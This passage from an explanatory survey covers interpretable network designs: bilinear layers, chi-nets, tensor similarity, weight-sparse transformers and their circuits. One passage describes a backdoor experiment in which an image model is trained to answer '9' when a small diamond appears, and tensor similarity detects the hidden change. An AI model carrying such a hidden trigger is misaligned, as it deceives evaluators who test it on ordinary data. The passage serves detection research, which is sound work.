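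Pearce and colleagues first trained a model with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits. They computed an interaction matrix for each digit's logit and found that each matrix had only a few large eigenvalues. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit barely changed the accuracy. Many of these eigenvectors looked like parts of digits. For example, the two strongest positive eigenvectors for 5 detect its top stroke in slightly different positions. The strongest eigenvectors were also similar between training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

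Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to find a weakness in the model. When they trained it without adding noise to the images, some eigenvectors were concentrated on pixels near the edge, where digits seldom appear. They used these eigenvectors to design, from the weights alone, a pattern of edge pixels that makes the model misread digits.

In another test, where they knew the right answer, they trained a bilinear model to decide whether an image resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. The model had one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector u closely matched the picture. This task suits the method unusually well, because (u · x)² is large when x matches either u or its opposite. The task came from a public challenge to reverse-engineer an ordinary network, and the method doesn't work on ordinary networks.

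Language models are harder because their middle layers have no obvious output directions like the ten digits. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of the MLP layers in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature responds to negations such as "not" and promotes words such as "good". Its largest interactions are between features for negation and features that promote words such as "bad", and neither kind activates it much alone. Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, much as in the x₁x₂ example. An approximation using only these two terms has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, and 0.76 when the feature is active. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit.

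They also tested many features in three models with up to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. That is good for such a short formula, but a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variance. The formula is exact if we keep every eigenvector.

But the features still come from an SAE, so the error in choosing nodes remains. How long the SAE is trained also affects how well the short formula works. When Pearce and colleagues trained an SAE 16 times longer, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the SAE's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

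### The cost of bilinear layers

Pearce and colleagues used a model with about 30 million parameters to compare bilinear layers with two gated designs: SwiGLU, which is common in current language models, and ReGLU, which uses a ReLU. Lower loss is better.

| MLP layer | Loss after the same amount of data | Loss after the same training time |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 1.337 | 1.337 |
| ReGLU | 1.332 | 1.337 |
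| SwiGLU | 1.321 | 1.336 |

The SwiGLU model needed 6% less data to match the bilinear model's final loss. The difference nearly disappeared when both models trained for the same amount of time, although faster code for the gated layers could make it reappear. The bilinear layers made training only slightly less efficient, at least for a small model trained on simple stories.

### Stack the layers into a χ-net

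A second bilinear layer multiplies the results of the first. Suppose the first layer computes x₁² − x₂² and the second squares it. The output is x₁⁴ − 2x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴, whose middle term contains both inputs. The inputs interact in the network as a whole even though they don't in the first layer, so reading each layer separately isn't enough.

Dooms and colleagues designed the χ-net (pronounced "chi-net") to make the whole network readable. It consists of an embedding, several bilinear layers and an unembedding. With three layers, its outputs before the final softmax are polynomials of degree up to 8. The input includes a constant 1, which lets these polynomials include single inputs and low-degree products.

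The network can be drawn as a tree. The third layer multiplies two copies of the second layer's output, each of which comes from two copies of the first layer's output, and so on down to eight copies of the input. The tree represents one large tensor that contains the entire function. Writing this tensor out would be hopeless, since 256 hidden numbers have about 5 × 10¹⁴ different products of eight. But researchers can analyse the tensor through the small tensors in the tree. Dooms and colleagues do this in three steps:

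1. **Orthogonalise.** Starting from the input, they rewrite each layer so that its output directions are perpendicular and have the same scale. They move any remaining scaling and mixing into the next layer, which leaves the network's output unchanged.
2. **Diagonalise.** Starting from the output, they calculate how much each hidden direction contributes to the whole tensor. They then rotate the hidden numbers so that the directions are in order of importance. The output is still unchanged.
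3. **Truncate.** They remove the least important directions from each layer. Only this step introduces an error.

To see why the first step matters, suppose one layer produces h₁ = 10x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and the next computes 0.01h₁² + 5h₂². From the first layer alone, h₁ looks ten times as important as h₂. If we move the factor of 10 into the next layer, that layer computes x₁² + 5x₂², and we can see that x₂ matters more.

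Dooms and colleagues tested the method on a three-layer χ-net that recognises digits in photographs of house numbers. The table gives the effective number of dimensions at each stage, a count to which weak dimensions contribute little.

| Stage | Each layer analysed separately | All layers analysed together |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
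| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

They could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss.

### An approximation with a known limit

Truncation makes the result an approximation again, but this time the error has a limit that researchers can calculate. Let χ be the original tensor, χ′ the truncated one, and L the number of bilinear layers. The norm ‖χ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For each layer, the second step produces a matrix that measures the importance of the hidden directions. If truncation removes at most a share

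ε² / (2^(L+1) − 1)

of each matrix's squared norm, then

‖χ − χ′‖ ≤ ε‖χ‖.

The denominator is the number of places where the cuts appear in the tree. It is 15 for three layers, so to guarantee an error of at most 10%, each cut can remove at most 0.067% of the squared norm. With ten layers, the denominator is 2,047 and the limit falls to about 0.0005%.

Unlike a transcoder's average error, this limit doesn't depend on a sample of data. For three layers, it implies that the two networks' outputs differ by at most ε‖χ‖‖x‖⁸ for any input x (including the constant). The limit can be very loose, since doubling the length of x multiplies it by 256. Dooms and colleagues leave a limit on the prediction loss to future work. The finding that 70% of the dimensions could be removed was measured on test images, and the limit doesn't guarantee it.

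The network they studied was also fairly simple. In its first two layers, about 90% of the interaction matrices' norm comes from multiplying by the constant, so these layers mostly add up their inputs. This made it easy to trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the image, where they looked like typical digits. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to have complicated interactions across layers that are harder to interpret.

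The abstract states that χ-nets "retain equal accuracy", but the results in the appendix don't quite support this.

| Number of layers | χ-net accuracy | ReLU network accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

The χ-net does worse than the ReLU network at every depth, and a one-layer ReLU network beats a three-layer χ-net. The appendix more accurately calls the result near parity. It also reports that longer training improved the ReLU networks but did not always improve the χ-nets.

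Memory is another obstacle, because the method's storage grows with the cube of the number of hidden dimensions. It needs to store about 17 million numbers for 256 dimensions, and would need to store about 69 billion for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B.

### From χ-nets to transformers

A transformer also needs a substitute for softmax attention. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses bilinear attention, in which each head computes two scores for a pair of positions and multiplies them to get the attention weight. This avoids softmax's exponentials and its division by a sum over all positions. Each score is a product of two quantities from the stream, so the weight has degree 4, and multiplying it by the vector that the head copies gives degree 5.

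Such models seem to train reasonably well. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports that, at 500 million parameters, the variant needed about 4% more data to match the ordinary model's loss. Allowing for weaknesses in the comparison, the author estimates a range from 15% worse to 10% better. These models are much larger than those in most work on χ-nets, but still far smaller than a leading language model.

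A model can perform well and still be hard to read as a whole. An attention layer of degree 5 followed by an MLP layer of degree 2 multiplies the degree by 10, so twelve such pairs can produce a polynomial of degree 10¹², even without normalisation. In the comments on that post, its author accepts that expanding such a model term by term would fail, because the number of terms grows exponentially. Researchers need methods that use the tree without expanding it.

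Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues developed a similarity score for checking whether two models compute the same function. They remove differences between the models' tensors that don't affect the output, then treat each tensor as a long vector and calculate the cosine similarity. The score is 1 only if the models' outputs are identical up to a positive factor. For example, if we swap the two sets of weights in our first neuron, it computes (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂), which is the same function. Comparing the weights directly, (1, 1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, 1), gives a similarity of 0, but the new score is 1.

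Tensor similarity could catch differences that tests on ordinary data miss. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a model on images of house numbers, then taught it to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. Comparing outputs on images without the diamond didn't reveal the change, but tensor similarity did, and it also identified 9 as the affected digit. They argue that ordinary networks don't seem to allow an efficient comparison of this kind.

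The score still depends on a choice of input distribution, though not on a dataset. The paper's version equals the expected agreement between the models' outputs on normally distributed random inputs. Real images and text are distributed very differently, so a low score could reflect differences that never matter in practice. A score of exactly 1 doesn't have this problem, but separately trained models will rarely reach it.

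*Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, lists just three substantive works on interpretability, and only the one on bilinear MLPs changes the model to make it multilinear. Another, TensorLens, rewrites an entire ordinary transformer as one tensor, but the tensor depends on the input. Like the linear pieces of a ReLU network, it doesn't give a single description that holds for every input.

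### Set most of the weights to zero

The second design keeps the usual nonlinear functions but gives each neuron so few inputs that people can understand its connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models on Python code at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept nearly all the weights at first and gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept about a quarter of the activations at each point, a much looser limit than the eight active neurons per layer in the children's story model.

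Sparse weights give individual entries of the residual stream meaning they lack in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero. Gao and colleagues can therefore use single entries as nodes, along with neurons and the entries of queries, keys and values, without first fitting an SAE or transcoder. Each nonzero weight is an edge.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They fixed every other node at its average activation. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction loss.

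The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. The first MLP layer produces one signal for any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Removing the circuits from the full model severely damaged performance on the tasks, whereas removing the three-neuron "mirror" circuit did not. The circuits are therefore nearly sufficient and necessary, at least by this test.

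### Predict a mistake from the circuit

The circuit for closing lists was a harder test for Gao and colleagues. The model must output the correct number of closing brackets, either one or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the previous tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold.

An average is a poor way to count brackets, because it falls as the text gets longer. Suppose the threshold is 0.15.

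| List | Open brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Brackets the model closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Nested, short | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Nested, long | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 1 (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake and found it in the full sparse model. They also made the model incorrectly close two brackets on a flat list by adding a comment that contained unmatched open brackets. This is strong evidence for the averaging mechanism, because they derived the failures from the circuit and then observed them in the whole network.

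But even this circuit was hard to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers' description leaves out further parts that have another 1,217 edges. They chose three circuits to interpret by hand because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In more complex tasks, many nodes still take part in several computations.

### The cost of sparse weights

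Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, the units that multiply these blocks are about 16 times faster than the general-purpose units, which can skip the zeros scattered through a sparse model. Gao and colleagues expect better software to reduce the gap but think sparse models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones. In a later post about kinds of sparsity, Leo Gao calls this a "terrible cost" but accepts it because sparse weights guarantee that no interference is hidden among the connections.

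Readability also trades off against ability. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. But Gao and colleagues have so far struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### A sparse model can still yield a false circuit

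Training a simpler network doesn't make the extraction method reliable. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. He then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Leo ran", the circuit had to predict "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Pruning found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

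Some circuits for real tasks were wrong as well. In one task, the model must choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people named in the prompt. Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. He ran the pruning 100 times, and many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such prompts.

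Normalisation explains part of the problem. A pruned circuit may write only a weak signal for the right answer, but the rest of the residual stream has shrunk too, so normalisation enlarges the signal. When Drori froze the normalisation divisors at the full model's values, the circuits needed many more nodes. Freezing made the circuits generalise better in one model but worse in another, so it isn't a complete solution.

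Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. He also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. His results therefore don't show that the published circuits are false. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. The comparison of circuit sizes also needs repeating with a stricter pruning method.

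### Explain one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the pruning problem is to study weights without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

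To test a description, they restored the weight only where the function was true, and then only where it was false. Suppose the loss is normally 2.000 and rises to 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.001, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it where the function is false lowers the loss only to 2.009, that recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 10%, so it is 90% here. A weight counted as interpretable if it scored at least 75% and the function was true on no more than half of the tokens.

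The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column includes only weights that passed reliably across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia 70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

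The sparse models did clearly better, and their relative advantage grew as the test became stricter. However, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model had no reliable description. The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31%, which doesn't match any column of these results. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the great majority of all parameters have an explanation, but mostly because they count the zeros, which make up about 98% to 99% of the weights.

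A description of when a weight matters also leaves out what it does. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, some of which respond to one-digit numbers and others to two- or three-digit numbers. This description is more detailed than the label "detects digits", but it doesn't explain how later layers use the neuron. The Python functions mostly look at one token and its neighbours, so they may also miss weights whose role is more complicated but understandable.

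### Can these designs explain existing models?

A researcher can make an existing model's SwiGLU layers bilinear instead of training a new model. The gate in a SwiGLU layer applies z × sigmoid(βz), usually with β = 1. If β is 0, the sigmoid is always ½ and the layer becomes bilinear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to 0 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while training it on another 120 million tokens. After 280 million more tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the change.

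This is promising, because the 400 million extra tokens are only about 0.01% of TinyLlama's original training data, and the gap was still shrinking. But the conversion leaves softmax attention in place. It may also change how the model computes its answers, which the loss doesn't measure, so circuits from the converted model may not apply to the original.

Gao and colleagues instead train a sparse model to match an ordinary one layer by layer. Before each attention and MLP layer, a "bridge" converts the ordinary model's activations into the sparse model's, and another map converts them back. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also rewards matching the ordinary model's outputs when some layers come from one model and the rest from the other. A model with four transformer blocks has eight attention and MLP layers, which allow 2⁸ = 256 mixtures, so the researchers train only on those that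 start in one model and switch once to the other.

The researchers tested the bridges on two tasks in a four-layer model. In the first, they set the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the value it takes for a single one, then used a bridge to translate the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second, a similar change to a signal for lines that should end in a colon also had the expected effect, but a weaker one.

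The bridges bring back the post-hoc approximation that sparse training was meant to avoid. Gao and colleagues point out that each bridge works like an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations. The sparse model is also a substitute, so it can match the ordinary model's outputs while using a different mechanism. Training on mixtures makes this less likely because the models must agree at every layer, but two successful interventions don't rule it out.

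There is some evidence that ordinary models use similar mechanisms without any bridge. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on long nested lists, as expected if they count brackets the way the circuit does. Sparse and ordinary models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, but this is weak evidence because some tokens are hard to predict by any method. The shared mistake on long lists is more specific, although a different mechanism could also cause it.

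Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3 and use their circuits to guide what to look for in larger models. They also suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow set of important prompts, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would take less compute than imitating a large model on all its training text, but the sparse model might not match the original on other prompts.
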